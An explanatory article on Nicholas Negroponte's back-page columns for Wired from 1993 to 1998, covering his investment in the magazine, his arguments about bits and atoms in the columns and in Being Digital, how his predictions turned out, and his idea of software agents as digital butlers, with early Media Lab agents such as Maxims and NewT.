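# Nicholas Negroponte's Wired columns, 1993 to 1998

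## How Negroponte came to fund Wired and write its back page

Nicholas Negroponte, the founding director of the Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), helped fund the launch of the American magazine Wired and wrote its last page from the first issue in January 1993 until December 1998. Wired covered the merging of computing, telecommunications and the media, which its founders called the Digital Revolution. In his columns, Negroponte argued that goods that could be sent as data would displace many physical goods, and that people would hand over much of their work with computers to software with detailed knowledge of them.

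A bit is the smallest unit of digital information, a 0 or a 1, but Negroponte used the word more loosely for anything a network can carry as data, such as a news story or a film. He also used the terms "interface" and "software agent". An interface is whatever a person and a computer use to communicate, such as a keyboard and screen, or speech. A software agent is a program that acts for somebody without waiting for a command at each step.

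Negroponte trained as an architect. Born in New York in 1943 to a Greek shipping magnate, he earned his master's degree in architecture at MIT in 1966 and joined the faculty the same year, according to the biography in Riptide's *Nicholas Negroponte*, part of an oral history of journalism and digital technology. He worked on computer-aided design because he believed that designing the design tool would give him more influence than designing a building, a motive he cheerfully called megalomania. In 1967 he founded the Architecture Machine Group, an MIT laboratory that worked on how people and computers communicate. In 1985 he and Jerome Wiesner, a former president of MIT, opened the Media Lab to bring the inventors of a new medium and its creative users into one building. Photography had developed that way, Negroponte told the Riptide interviewers, whereas engineers had invented television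 and then handed it to others to use. He raised money for the laboratory with a diagram of three overlapping rings for computing, broadcasting and publishing, nearly the same subjects that Wired would later cover.

### The investment

In the late 1980s Louis Rossetto, an American journalist, was editing a small computer magazine in Amsterdam called Electric Word. Jane Metcalfe, his business and romantic partner, worked on it with him. Negroponte told Thomas Bass in *Being Nicholas*, an interview that Wired ran in November 1995, that Rossetto had interviewed him for Electric Word in an Amsterdam bar. Negroponte said that back at MIT he asked his colleague Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, if he had ever heard of the magazine, and Minsky replied that he read it faithfully.

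Rossetto and Metcalfe later sent Negroponte a funding proposal for a new magazine. By then they had spent a year collecting rejections, according to Edge's *The Buccaneer*, a profile of Rossetto. A Dutch entrepreneur, Eckart Wintzen, had kept them going by paying in advance for advertising and a thousand subscriptions, according to Surf Wiki's *Wired (magazine)*, a copy of the Wikipedia article. In February 1992, soon after reading the proposal, Negroponte went to the third TED conference, a gathering on technology, entertainment and design. There he saw Rossetto again, met Metcalfe for the first time and asked how much money they needed. They named a figure, he said "Fine", and they shook hands on it.

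Negroponte invested $75,000 of his own money, according to Edge. Dave Karpf, who is writing a history of the digital future from Wired's back issues, adds that he received 10 percent of the business and a back-page column in return. Karpf draws here on Gary Wolf's 2002 book about the magazine. Documents the company later filed are consistent with this account but don't prove it. In May 1996 Wired Ventures, the magazine's parent, filed a share prospectus with the SEC, the US securities regulator. It lists Rossetto, Metcalfe, Negroponte and the software entrepreneur Charles Jackson as members of the original partnership, formed in October 1992. It also records that two unnamed seed investors put in $225,000 between them. If those two were Negroponte and Jackson, and Negroponte paid $75,000, then Jackson paid $150,000. By May 1996 Negroponte held 7.6 percent of the company, about what one would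 expect of a 10 percent stake after several rounds of new investors.

Funding Wired was not obviously a good bet. Karpf retells a story from Wolf's book in which Negroponte and the two founders pitched the magazine to a New York media banker. The banker asked about circulation ratios that any publisher ought to know, and Rossetto could not answer. On the street afterwards, Metcalfe asked Negroponte whether he wanted his money back.

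Most accounts, including those by Edge and Riptide, call Negroponte the first investor. He did not correct the interviewer in Collaborative Fund's *Eight questions for Nicholas Negroponte* who also called him that. But Jackson (2021), in *Why I Invested in Wired Magazine*, says that Negroponte had promised to invest only if someone else did. Jackson says he then wrote the first cheque that the founders received, and Negroponte's followed. According to the Surf Wiki article, Negroponte agreed first, but Jackson's money reached the bank first. That is probably right, although the article cites Jackson's post and so is hardly independent evidence. Negroponte's own account describes a question, an answer and a handshake, and only Jackson mentions a condition.

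His memory of the deal is not perfect either. He told Collaborative Fund that they had closed it at the second TED conference, "as I recall", and that he did it out of friendship with Rossetto and Metcalfe. But in 1995 he had said they shook hands on it the first time he met Metcalfe, so his friendship with her, at least, was very new. He gave a more businesslike reason for writing the column. He told Bass that early in the negotiation he had asked to protect his investment "by helping", because if the magazine then failed, he would be partly to blame.

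### Sixty-six columns

John Battelle, the founding managing editor, put the back page on his tracking board while the staff were still assembling the first issue. The launch can safely be dated to January 1993, but the exact day is uncertain. Battelle (2025), in *Get Wired*, gives 2 January and remembers the staff smuggling copies into MacWorld Expo, an Apple trade show in San Francisco, and handing them out at the top of an escalator. The Surf Wiki article gives 6 January, with copies reaching newsstands two weeks later. The prospectus gives only the month. Some later writers cite the issue as March 1993, which may well be a cover date, since magazines often carry a date later than the day they go on sale.

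The fullest guide to what he wrote is the index on his MIT home page, Negroponte's *WIRED Columns*. It lists 66 titles, one for every issue. Six are from 1993, when Wired was not yet monthly, and twelve are from each of the next five years. According to the Surf Wiki article, he laid out the first column like an email message, but with an obviously fake address. The address was corrected in the second issue.

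Television and telecommunications dominate the early titles. His first column, "HDTV: What's Wrong With this Picture?", was about high-definition television. He followed it in April 1993 with a column on whether the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses the American airwaves, would start to regulate bits. Other columns that year covered bandwidth (the capacity of a line to carry data) and the set-top box, which he described as an electronic toll booth. He kept returning to these industries, with "The Future of Phone Companies" in September 1996 and "Dear PTT" in April 1997. PTTs were state post and telephone monopolies, then common in Europe.

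Negroponte also wrote many columns about the interface, which he had been researching for a quarter of a century. "Talking to Computers" and "Talking with Computers" appeared in February and March 1994, and he later covered wearable machines, displays and "affective computing", which concerns computers and human emotion. He wrote about schools in July 1994 and September 1998. As the web grew, he wrote more about commerce and government, including two columns on how to pay for things online, one on taxes and one on anonymity. Some titles, such as "Laptop Envy", don't fit an obvious field.

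Only two of the 66 titles include the word "agents": "Less Is More: Interface Agents as Digital Butlers", from June 1994, and "000 000 111: Double Agents", from March 1995, in which the digits are binary for 007, James Bond's number. Titles are only a rough guide to contents, so two is the minimum number of columns about agents. Still, subscribers in those years would have read Negroponte criticizing television and telephone companies far more often than predicting intelligent software.

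### Sponsors and readers

Those companies also funded his laboratory. Negroponte told Bass that MIT gave the Media Lab no money. The lab ran on sponsorship and spent about $25 million a year, and a medium-sized sponsor paid $250,000. By late 1995 it had 105 corporate sponsors, including computer makers, telephone companies and newspaper publishers. Sponsors had told him several times that they disliked what he wrote. None had withdrawn its funding, but he admitted to "some tension" and doubted that the column, or *Being Digital*, the bestselling book he had made from it, served the lab's interests. He saw "a certain inconsistency" between running a laboratory on corporate money and writing what he called a snappy back page, and thought he could probably do nothing about it.

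Negroponte deserves some credit for the admission, since he volunteered it in a magazine that many of his sponsors read. It doesn't establish whether the sponsors ever changed what he wrote. The index provides a little evidence that they changed little or nothing, since his column on the future of phone companies came ten months after the interview. He also had a second interest to declare, as part-owner of the magazine. Karpf finds the undisclosed conflicts of interest in early Wired staggering, citing a flattering 1994 feature on a consultancy that had invested in the magazine. Negroponte's case was more open, since Bass's introduction describes him as an investor in Wired as well as its columnist.

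Readers wrote to him directly, sending up to 30 messages a day. He described the messages as either very flattering or very nasty. Some people told him that they had changed jobs because of a column. He always replied politely to the abusive messages, and the writers, caught off guard, usually apologised. He conceded that they had been right a couple of times and he had made a mistake. He also knew that email gave him a lopsided audience. His opinion piece for The New York Times about people who were not online, whom he called the "digital homeless", drew only six or seven emails because those people had no way to send one.

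Negroponte's angriest mail was about "Learning by Doing", the July 1994 column on computers in schools. Many teachers wrote that they knew more about the subject than he did because they were the ones in the classroom. He had expected more trouble from "Why Europe Is So Unwired", published two months later. It annoyed some young Europeans, who objected that he was really writing about France.

The column also changed how others saw him. By 1995, lecture hosts were introducing him as Wired's senior columnist, and some forgot to mention the Media Lab. He found this amusing, and called his work for Wired a flash in the pan compared with his life's work at MIT.

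### The sale of Wired and his return

For a few months in 1996, Negroponte's investment in Wired looked likely to make him a fortune. The May prospectus offered 5.5 million new shares at an expected $10 to $12 each, and his 2,420,478 shares would have been worth between $24 million and $29 million on paper. The Independent's *Wall Street welcomes the cyber contender* used the higher figure and quoted a media consultant who thought the price absurd. Magazines normally sold for one or two times their yearly revenue, and Wired was asking for more than 17 times. The company had lost $6.5 million in 1995 on revenue of $25 million, and much of the loss came from its expansion on the web.

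Wired Ventures postponed the offering in the summer, tried again in October at a lower valuation, and withdrew again. The company blamed market conditions, but analysts had laughed at the prospectus (Salon, 1996). Short of cash, Rossetto and Metcalfe turned to two investment firms, Providence and Tudor, and lost control of the company in March 1998. That May it agreed to sell the magazine to Condé Nast, the publisher of Vogue and Vanity Fair, whose parent already owned a share of Wired. Telepolis' *Snapped up by the Jaws of the Mediasaurus*, written soon afterwards, gives the reported price as $80 million, while Karpf and the Surf Wiki article both give $90 million. Negroponte kept writing the back page for another half year under the new owner. His last column, "Beyond Digital", ran in December 1998.

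The sale price alone does not show how much Negroponte earned from his investment. Karpf, who did not know how far later investors had diluted the stake, guessed that Negroponte had done extremely well. But the company kept the proceeds of the magazine sale and used part of them to run its remaining business, a group of websites. It then agreed to sell that business to the web portal Lycos. The best evidence is Lycos' merger filing, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-4 Registration Statement* (1999), which lists Negroponte as holding 1,210,239 shares at the end of 1998. That was exactly half his 1996 holding, but the company had merged every two shares into one in the meantime, so he had apparently neither bought nor sold any.

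According to the papers, he would receive an estimated 60,391 Lycos shares. On the same assumptions, he would also receive $1,291.82 in cash for every thousand Wired Ventures shares, or about $1.56 million. At $99.55, the average Lycos price used in the filing for a closing on 12 March 1999, the Lycos shares would have been worth about $6 million. The total, about $7.6 million, was roughly a hundred times his investment, if he only ever put in $75,000, and about a quarter of his paper wealth in 1996.

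This is an estimate from before the deal closed. According to the Surf Wiki article, the founders and early investors threatened to sue over the division of the proceeds, and the controlling investors conceded before the sale went through in June 1999. His final share may therefore have been larger. Lycos's stock price had also more than doubled since the two companies set their terms, and nobody has published whether or when he sold.

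## Bits and atoms, from the columns to Being Digital

Negroponte's column for January 1995, "Bits and Atoms", describes his visit to one of the five largest American chip makers. The receptionist asked whether he had a laptop and what it was worth. He said between one and two million dollars. She asked to see it, decided that his old Apple PowerBook was worth $2,000, wrote that down and let him in. Negroponte used the story again in the first chapter of *Being Digital*, which the online publisher OBS later put on the web. He used the word "atoms" for physical goods, which somebody has to make, store and ship. The receptionist had valued only the laptop's atoms, while he was valuing its files, which by his figures were worth 500 to 1,000 times as much as the machine.

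The story works as a joke about old habits of valuing things, but it is a poor guide to what bits sell for. If Negroponte had a second copy of the files at MIT, the theft of the laptop would have cost him about $2,000. The files would fetch a million dollars only from a buyer who had no cheaper way to get them. In the rest of his argument, bits have an advantage over atoms because they are cheap to copy, but this also makes them hard to charge for. Some of his worst predictions ran into this problem.

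### From cheap copies to machines that choose

The argument starts from the fact that sending a copy of a file across the world over a network costs almost nothing, while a physical copy needs a factory, a warehouse and a truck. Negroponte's example in the book is a retreat in Vancouver for executives of the record company PolyGram. The company sent samples of its forthcoming releases by courier, on CDs, videocassettes and CD-ROMs, and some got stuck in customs. Negroponte spent the same day in his hotel room exchanging data with MIT, none of which had to clear customs.

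He also put inventory, shipping and returns at 45 percent of the cost of a textbook. James Grimmelmann, a legal scholar who went through *Being Digital* page by page in The Laboratorium's *Being Strange* (2007), accepts the number for the sake of argument but calls it deeply misleading. College students often sell their textbooks back for half the price, and the next students buy them for three-quarters of it. Grimmelmann thinks the 45 percent reflects that peculiar market far more than the cost of moving paper.

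Bits from every medium can also travel together. Vinyl, film and paper each need their own equipment, but one line can carry sound, pictures and text as data, and one machine can handle them all. A database of early internet predictions at Elon University preserves many passages on this from the book and the columns. In one, a television station sends out data without knowing whether the viewer's set will turn it into a spoken report, a printed map or a cartoon with a Disney character. A station could deliver a newspaper in the same way.

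Some bits can also describe other bits. Negroponte expected digital programmes to arrive with extra data attached, according to another passage at Elon University. The simplest data would give the picture's resolution and shape, so that any set could display it properly. Other data would let a viewer turn a knob to change a film from X-rated to PG. Viewers already controlled brightness and volume, and he thought they would one day control "sex, violence, and political leaning" too.

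With such labels, a machine could choose for its owner. Negroponte described two ways to personalize news. In one, the newspaper's computers pick stories for each reader and send only those. In the other, The New York Times broadcasts perhaps 5,000 stories to everybody, and the reader's own machine keeps the few that suit his interests, habits or plans for the day. "The future will not be one or the other, but both," he wrote, in the passage quoted by Elon University. He also wanted a software agent to choose television programs, since no viewer could look through everything on offer. The agent would depend on labels because he expected machines to have only a limited understanding of video "for the next 30 years or so", according to Elon University.

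Negroponte concluded that three kinds of business would have to change. Broadcasters would lose control of the schedule, because viewers could ask for the evening news at any hour. Publishers, who had always both gathered information and manufactured objects, would have less and less use for the manufacturing. Shops that rented or sold recordings would lose their customers to the network. But makers of cashmere sweaters and Chinese food, he wrote, would need couriers and bicycles for centuries, however much computers helped with design and marketing.

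Negroponte's example for publishing was John Markoff, who covered computing for The New York Times. According to Elon University, Negroponte said he would willingly pay Markoff two cents for each story, and imagined one in every 200 internet users doing the same. That would bring in $100 a story from 5,000 subscribers for every million people online. He argued that moving atoms takes an enormous company, but that moving bits in principle does not. He then added "Almost", because he would never have heard of Markoff without the newspaper. This is a large exception, since readers still have to find a writer worth paying even when delivery no longer requires printing presses and trucks.

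### Four columns on television

Negroponte first made these arguments against the television industry. In 1993 the industry's main project was high-definition television (HDTV), which offered a sharper and wider picture. His first column dismissed HDTV in its opening lines, quoted in Silicon Valley Watcher's *Eisner dives into Web TV* (2007): "Picture resolution? Of course not. What's wrong is the programming." He wanted the industry to work on choice. TV Technology's *Seeing the Forest Beyond the Trees* reports other remarks from that year, in which he preferred a single channel of video on demand to the 500 channels that cable companies were planning. He said a telephone company could keep 10,000 programmes on a central computer and send each household only the one it had asked for. He called it "silly" to send all 10,000 so that somebody could watch one.

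Streaming services now work much like this. Viewers wanted the sharper picture as well, though, and high definition became the ordinary standard.

Negroponte also thought that the telephone companies already had the wires for it. In "Debunking Bandwidth", from June 1993, he argued that ordinary copper lines could carry video on demand. He saw no reason to worry about billions of bits per second when nobody had yet made creative use of 1.5 to 6 million. In the passage at Elon University, he wrote that he would need billions when he watched holographic television or had a can of spinach teleported into his home.

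"The Bit Police", from April 1993, was about the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters. A station with a digital signal could send anything, including a newspaper. Negroponte opposed any attempt to police what the bits represented, and predicted that there would be none. He thought the FCC was too smart to try, since its job was to help new services spread. He wrote that nobody could limit the freedom to broadcast bits any more than the Romans could stop Christianity, though "the Washington lions" would eat a few early data broadcasters. This prediction, preserved at Elon University, is hard to test because it allows for some interference. By November 1995 he was less relaxed. When Bass asked him about a wiretapping bill, he called the bit police "a big one" and compared the legal system to a half-dead fish flopping on a dock.

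Sharon Strover, a professor of communication at the University of Texas, summarizes *Being Digital* as predicting that the airwaves would increasingly carry messages between individuals, while mass broadcasting might move entirely to fibre-optic cable. People now call this swap the "Negroponte switch". Mobile phones and streaming have largely confirmed the prediction.

The August 1993 column, "Set-Top Box As Electronic Toll Booth", opposed the boxes that cable companies placed between their lines and customers' televisions. As its title suggests, a company that controlled the box could charge for whatever passed through it. Negroponte instead proposed "open-architecture TV", a set for which any firm could make parts and programs, as firms already did for the personal computer. In Being Digital he conceded that the computer had been "out-boxed" in the first round, but predicted it would make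 a triumphant comeback. In the passage available at Elon University, he wrote that the set-top box would shrink to a credit-card-sized insert for a PC, and concluded, "There is no TV-set industry in the future".

That was already a change of mind for Negroponte. When Bass asked him in November 1995 what he had changed his mind about in the previous five years, he named open-architecture television. He had expected the television to become the home's main information device, and told Bass "I was wrong", as Elon University also records. He still believed that one machine would do both jobs, but now he expected it to be the PC instead of the television.

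### How the columns became a book

Knopf published *Being Digital* in 1995, at $30 for 256 pages, according to a *Publishers Weekly* review. Negroponte had written 18 columns by the end of 1994, and the book (Negroponte, 1995) has 18 chapters, but the chapters do not match the columns one for one. Four chapters kept the main title of a column.

| Column | Date | Chapter |
|---|---|---|
| "The Bit Police" | April 1993 | 4 |
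| "Debunking Bandwidth" | June 1993 | 2 |
| "Less Is More" | June 1994 | 12 |
| "Prime Time Is My Time" | August 1994 | 14 |

Other columns probably appear in the book under new titles. The chapter "20/20 VR" seems to correspond to a November 1993 column on virtual reality, and "Can We Talk About This?" to the two columns on speaking to computers. No chapter is named after the columns on HDTV and set-top boxes, but the book includes their arguments.

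Negroponte mainly added structure. The columns had moved from subject to subject, while the book has three parts of six chapters each, on bits, the interface and daily life. It therefore gives interfaces, including the agents of "Less Is More", as much room as the media business. He also added an introduction, an epilogue and new examples such as the PolyGram retreat.

He described the work in his February 1995 column, "Being Digital: A Book (P)review". He had "mined" the old columns for themes and learned that "bits are bits, but all bits are not created equal". He argued that a bit of *Gone with the Wind* could not cost the same as a bit of email. He also rejected charging by the minute or the mile, because satellites made distance irrelevant and a network would deliver five hours of music in under five seconds. These passages, as reproduced by Elon University, are hard to reconcile with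 "Debunking Bandwidth". Five hours of music, compressed to 128,000 bits per second, is about 2.3 billion bits. Sending it in five seconds requires about 460 million bits per second, over 75 times the upper figure that he had said nobody was yet using well.

In the same column, Negroponte admits that he had no answer to the problem raised by the million-dollar laptop. "We are clueless about the ownership of bits," he wrote, according to Elon University, and he predicted that copyright law would disintegrate. He also compared computer systems to societies, a parallel he had left out of the book. Closed, proprietary designs had ruined once great companies such as Wang and Data General, and he thought rigid hierarchies would erode in the same way. The passage at Elon University gives no argument for why countries should behave like computer companies.

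The bestseller *Being Digital* has appeared in more than 40 languages, according to Negroponte's later biographies. In 1996 OBS released it free on the web. According to that edition's introduction, sponsors would pay the author and publisher a few pennies each time a reader clicked on an advertising link. OBS called this the "Gumball Machine Model".

### How the predictions turned out

Negroponte was right that books, news and films would reach people as data, but he was less reliable on the order and timing. In *Being Digital*, he predicted that rented videocassettes would be the first entertainment goods that bits displaced, partly because customers hated returning them. He had heard that late fines made up $3 billion of the $12 billion Americans spent on rentals. Music went first, thanks to the MP3 format. The mistake surprised Grimmelmann, since sound takes far fewer bits than video.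 Negroponte's own argument about the cost of moving bits should have led him to expect music to go first.

In "Prime Time Is My Time", Negroponte predicted that video rental shops had a decade left, according to Elon University. Thirteen years later, Grimmelmann described the largest chain, Blockbuster, as "on the ropes" but still in business. It filed for bankruptcy in 2010.

Printed books have lasted much better. Negroponte had conceded that they were light, cheap, and easy to read and leaf through. In the passage at Elon University, he told Bass that the argument over their future was only about "variations in display technology". He seems to have had less patience with bookshops, many of which have survived. A reader who commented on Grimmelmann's post remembered objecting to a column that dismissed them. The reader had argued that people need serendipity, and said Negroponte replied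 that it was nice but no longer a basis for a business.

He also predicted that by 2005 Americans would spend more hours on the internet than watching network television. Grimmelmann calls this "dead-on", but gives no figures. "Network" television excludes most cable channels, which made the prediction easier to fulfil.

A less famous prediction has aged better. In 1994 Negroponte noted that Americans had bought 3.1 million camcorders the year before, and argued that each person could become "an unlicensed TV station". In the column, archived at Elon University, he wrote that telephone executives understood why homes needed fast connections but could not see why anyone would want to send as much as they received. He had described something very like YouTube, so PopMatters is too harsh when it argues, about 15 years after the book, that he could not anticipate social media or peer-to-peer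 sharing. He did not, however, foresee what such a service would do to the companies he was advising.

Most new television sets contain a computer and run programs, so Negroponte was roughly right about the technology. But the PC did not absorb the television set, and people still buy sets as televisions.

His prediction about payment was worse. In PopMatters' reading of the book, he expected media companies to digitize their archives and charge for each viewing, with customers paying extra for personal selections and advertising in decline. Instead, search and advertising became the largest business online. Negroponte was inconsistent, though. According to Elon University, he wrote in a 1995 column that new ways of paying for television would "probably" rest on "advertising and transactions". A year later, advertisers were paying for the free edition of his own book. PopMatters was too pessimistic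 about the media companies, because studios and record labels now earn a great deal from their archives through subscriptions. Those customers mostly pay by the month, which differs from both paying per viewing and relying on advertising.

### Was there ever a digital world?

Thomas Haigh (2014), a historian of computing, objects to the idea behind all these predictions in *We Have Never Been Digital*. He points out that "digital" began as an engineering term. A digital computer represents quantities as digits, while an analog computer uses something physical, such as a voltage, that rises and falls with the quantity. By the 1970s nearly all computers were digital, and engineers rarely used the word. Wired and Negroponte revived it in the 1990s as the name of a new way of life.

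Haigh calls this "rupture talk", a term he takes from the historian Gabrielle Hecht for the claim that a technology is powerful enough to free people from history. The claim gives the speaker an excuse to ignore any precedent for slower or patchier change. In Haigh's view, old and new tools always mix, and all information has some physical form. People regard streaming a film and making a video call as separate activities, even on the same device, and they don't describe booking a hotel online as a visit to cyberspace.

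He also suspects that some of the visions served Negroponte's own interests. In *Being Digital*, Negroponte imagined cuff links communicating by low-orbiting satellite. He was on the board of Motorola, which was putting billions of dollars into Iridium, a network of such satellites. Iridium's business collapsed within months of its launch in 1998.

Haigh overstates Negroponte's position when he summarizes it as saying that everything that mattered would consist of bits. Negroponte made an exception for sweaters and food, and wrote in February 1995 that bits must turn back into atoms before anyone can enjoy them. Haigh's criticism works better against the slogan "bits are bits". If songs, films and news were all the same stuff, one would expect their industries to change in much the same way, but they changed at different times, and people pay for their products differently.

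Negroponte's emphasis shifted in the later columns. "Tangible Bits", from May 1997, shares its title with a Media Lab research project on joining the physical and digital worlds. The researchers complained that people lived in both worlds but could reach the digital one only through screens, and they wanted people to reach it through everyday objects and surfaces instead. Negroponte had made a similar complaint in 1995, when he called human input to machines "Paleolithic". In this work, people need atoms to get access to bits, so atoms are more than the goods that bits displace.

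In "Beyond Digital", his last column, Negroponte went further and declared the digital revolution over. People were beginning to take the technology for granted, he wrote, and would soon notice it "only by its absence", as they do air and drinking water. Haigh, who misdates the column to 1997, treats it as an admission that change is uneven. It reads more like a claim of victory, since only a technology that has spread everywhere can become as ordinary as water. Negroponte reused the title for a talk at the Long Now Foundation (2013), where he was still criticizing leftover "atoms thinking". His examples were newspapers that considered paper essential to what they were and telephone companies that thought they should charge more for distance.

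## How the digital butler was meant to work

If bits cost almost nothing to send, people will receive far more of them than they can use. Negroponte took up this problem in June 1994, in "Less Is More: Interface Agents as Digital Butlers". He wrote that, by some estimates, fibre-optic lines would carry as much as 100 billion bits per second into the home. He thought people wanted fewer bits, though most assumed that more was better. In the passage at Elon University, his example is a newspaper at 7 a.m. on a workday, when a reader has no time to browse. He expected that reader would rather pay The New York Times $10 for ten pages than $1 for a hundred. Each page would cost a hundred times as much, and the extra money would pay for the selection.

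Negroponte gave the job of selecting to an interface agent, software with knowledge of both the task and the user. He called it a digital butler, after a well-trained English one. Users usually operated computers by direct manipulation, pointing, clicking and typing through every step. With an agent, they would delegate, saying what they wanted and leaving the software to find the steps. According to Elon University, Negroponte predicted in *Being Digital* that agents would become the main way people and computers communicate. He expected critics to call his dream of more human computers unrealizable, and replied that if anything it was not ambitious enough.

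### Inside the agent

Negroponte's simplest case was the telephone. The butler answers, recognizes the caller and judges whether this is a good moment to disturb its employer, and it may even tell a white lie. Callers it recognizes have an advantage over strangers, which Negroponte thought was fine. In the passage at Elon University, he wrote that such an agent must hold knowledge about its field and about its owner's tastes, inclinations and acquaintances within that field. An agent's record of its owner is called its user model. An answering machine of the time could take a call, but it had no record of who its owner's friends were.

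In *Designing Agents as if People Mattered*, Thomas Erickson, a designer at Apple, writes that adaptive software of this kind notices an event, interprets it and responds. In the telephone case, the agent might notice a call, interpret it as the owner's sister ringing during dinner, and respond by asking her to try later. It can go wrong at any step. It can mistake the caller, fail to notice that the owner is eating dinner, or get both right and then apply a rule the owner dislikes.

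The Daily Me, a newspaper that software assembles for one reader, has the same parts. Negroponte imagined an agent that could read every newspaper and catch every broadcast in the world, then write a personal summary. In *Being Digital* he added that it would mix the headlines with minor stories about the reader's acquaintances, people he would see the next day and places he was about to visit. The user model therefore needs a diary and an address book as well as a list of favourite subjects. It also has to account for the day and time, because a reader who wants ten pages on Monday morning may enjoy browsing a hundred on Sunday afternoon.

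Negroponte did not think a questionnaire could supply all this. He compared the process to working with an estate agent, who shows a buyer one house after another and learns from how well each one fits. A buyer who turns down three houses on busy roads reveals a preference she might never have put on a form. Software that selects news could learn in the same way from the stories a reader skips. But it would have to make mistakes in order to learn, and its owner would have to put up with them until its model improved.

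In the passage at Elon University, he also expected many programs and appliances, each "pretty good at one thing" and very good at communicating with the others, and rejected the idea of one all-knowing program. A person would send out agents to collect information, as an army commander sends out a scout, and those agents would send out more. The person would state a wish only once, at the start. According to Elon University, Negroponte contrasted this with exploring the web through Mosaic, an early browser, which he considered closer to direct manipulation. In "Double Agents", from March 1995, he predicted that agents would browse the internet for people, and that almost as few people would browse it themselves as used libraries at the time. Elon University's record of the prediction gives no date for when this would happen.

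### A wink across the table

Delegating a task saves time only if explaining it takes less time than doing it. The journalist David Tebbutt heard Negroponte explain in a talk in about 1989 how a very short message could be enough. In Negroponte's example, a husband winks at his wife across a restaurant table and she smiles back (Tebbutt, 1989, *Nicholas Negroponte on the computer as a theatrical experience*). Each has sent only one bit, but each recalls many paragraphs of information.

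A wink carries one bit of information, since the only alternative is no wink. Two people who have spent years together can use it to convey paragraphs, because both already remember them and the wink only has to indicate which to recall. The same wink from a stranger would mean very little. Negroponte wanted agents to share enough history with their owners that a small request could set off a large amount of work.

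Negroponte illustrated the idea with a secretary who is asked for the last letter from "that Spencer fellow at Imperial" and finds the one from Professor Spence. A literal search for "Spencer" would fail, but the secretary knows whom her employer writes to. Negroponte thought this beat "mousing around" one's own computer, and he expected an electronic agent to take over the search. He predicted that within ten years the screen made to look like a desktop would give way to something more like a theatre, with a cast of electronic maids, secretaries and gardeners waiting for work, but the desktop lasted longer than that.

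### Speech, senses and emotion

Negroponte's two columns from early 1994, "Talking to Computers" and "Talking with Computers", were about speech. He argued in *Being Digital* that a computer should be able to tell "Kissinger" from "kissing her" by understanding what the speaker means, because the two sound so similar. According to Elon University, he also wanted machines to understand nonverbal language, and complained that the burden of interaction fell entirely on people.

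Tebbutt reports that Negroponte preferred speech for practical reasons. It works in the dark and from across a room, a microphone and loudspeaker take up less space than a keyboard and screen, and tone of voice carries information that typed words lack. Twelve companies were then developing navigation systems for cars, and Negroponte said all of them were wrong to put a display between the front seats. He thought a driver needed the equivalent of a passenger who could read maps and give directions aloud. Modern systems give spoken directions but also have a display.

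Negroponte's research team had a speech recognizer that did badly whenever people's voices changed under stress, which tended to happen when sponsors came for a demonstration. A student programmed the computer to say "uh-huh" whenever the speaker paused. People relaxed and accuracy rose sharply, although the program was no better at identifying sounds. Negroponte concluded that recognizing words was only part of the problem, and that speech researchers cared too much about transcription and too little about communication. The change from "to" to "with" in the titles of his columns seems to reflect the same view. Tech Monitor reported that in a keynote at Siggraph, the main computer graphics conference, he also urged graphics researchers to think about how people communicate with computers instead of drawing teapots.

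Few of his colleagues in interface research were so sure about speech. Shneiderman and Maes (1997), in *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*, disagreed about much else, but both doubted that speech would become the main way to communicate with computers. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, said that speaking a command takes up short-term memory that people need for solving problems, whereas they can point and think at the same time. Pattie Maes, who ran the software agents group at Negroponte's laboratory, had not used speech in her research, mainly because the systems often failed to understand her accent. She favoured it for drivers, whose hands are busy, or as a supplement to pointing.

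Negroponte used the title of his October 1994 column, "Sensor Deprived", as a general complaint about computers. He explained it most fully in *Digital Fables and Foibles*, a chapter of *Being Digital*. He wrote that a thermostat measures the temperature of the wall and doesn't detect whether anybody in the room feels cold, and that personal computers were just as unable to sense the people using them. He wanted rooms that could detect when somebody had sat down to eat, gone to sleep or stepped into the shower. The telephone butler depends on this ability to choose a good moment to interrupt its owner. Negroponte later told The Independent, in *He's the man they call the digital Nostradamus*, that computers were on their way to overcoming the problem and that the next big wave was "understanding".

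The column for April 1996, "Affective Computing", shares its title with a technical report by Rosalind Picard, a researcher at the Media Lab. Picard proposed that computers should recognize and express emotion. She cited neurological studies that found emotion plays an essential part in human thought and perception, and argued that emotion might improve a computer's decisions as well as its service to people. Picard (1999), in *Affective Computing for HCI*, accepted that some machines work well as rigid tools. Emotion becomes useful when a machine has to adapt to its user, because the user's frustration, confusion or dislike can show when and how it should change. If its owner frowned at an unwelcome call, a digital butler could take that as a correction without the owner having to type one.

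### What the Media Lab had built

By the mid-1990s, Maes's group had working agents for several of the butler's duties. MIT News' *Software agents can smooth users' interactions with computers*, from August 1995, describes three of them. Maxims tracked what a person did with email from different senders and, after some training, displayed a suggested action beside each new message, such as archiving or deleting it. A calendar agent scheduled meetings for times when everybody was free and took account of their priority. NewT came closest to the Daily Me. It gave each user a set of agents for Usenet, a collection of online discussion groups, with perhaps one agent for politics and another for sport. These agents recommended articles based on patterns in what the user read. The user could also give an agent a paragraph and ask for similar articles.

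Maes said that her agents were not very intelligent and that each useful one had a single area of expertise. This matched Negroponte's forecast of many specialists better than his butler. An agent in an unfamiliar situation could also request recommendations from others through a shared bulletin board, and learn over time which agents gave good ones.

HOMR recommended music and Webhound recommended web pages, both using a method Maes's group called automated collaborative filtering. A new user filled in a survey, or gave Webhound a list of favourite web addresses. The software compared the resulting profile with everybody else's, found the user's "nearest neighbors", and based its recommendations on their tastes. In an invented example of the arithmetic, four listeners have rated albums from 1 to 5, and the software must decide whether to recommend album D to Ann.

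| Listener | Album A | Album B | Album C | Album D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 5 | 1 | 4 | not heard |
| Carl | 5 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Dora | 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Evan | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

One simple way to measure the distance between two listeners is to add up the differences between their ratings. For albums A, B and C, Carl's ratings differ from Ann's by 0, 1 and 0, a distance of 1. Evan's distance from Ann is 2, and Dora's is 10. Ann's two nearest neighbours are therefore Carl and Evan. They gave album D an average of 4.5, so the software recommends it to Ann. Including Dora, whose taste is the opposite of Ann's, would have lowered the average to 3.3.

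The software needs no information about the music itself because it uses other people's ratings in place of the labels that Negroponte had expected agents to depend on. Its recommendations improve as more people join, but it cannot recommend an album that nobody has rated. Ratings also contain nothing about Ann's plans for tomorrow, which Negroponte had wanted her newspaper to take into account.

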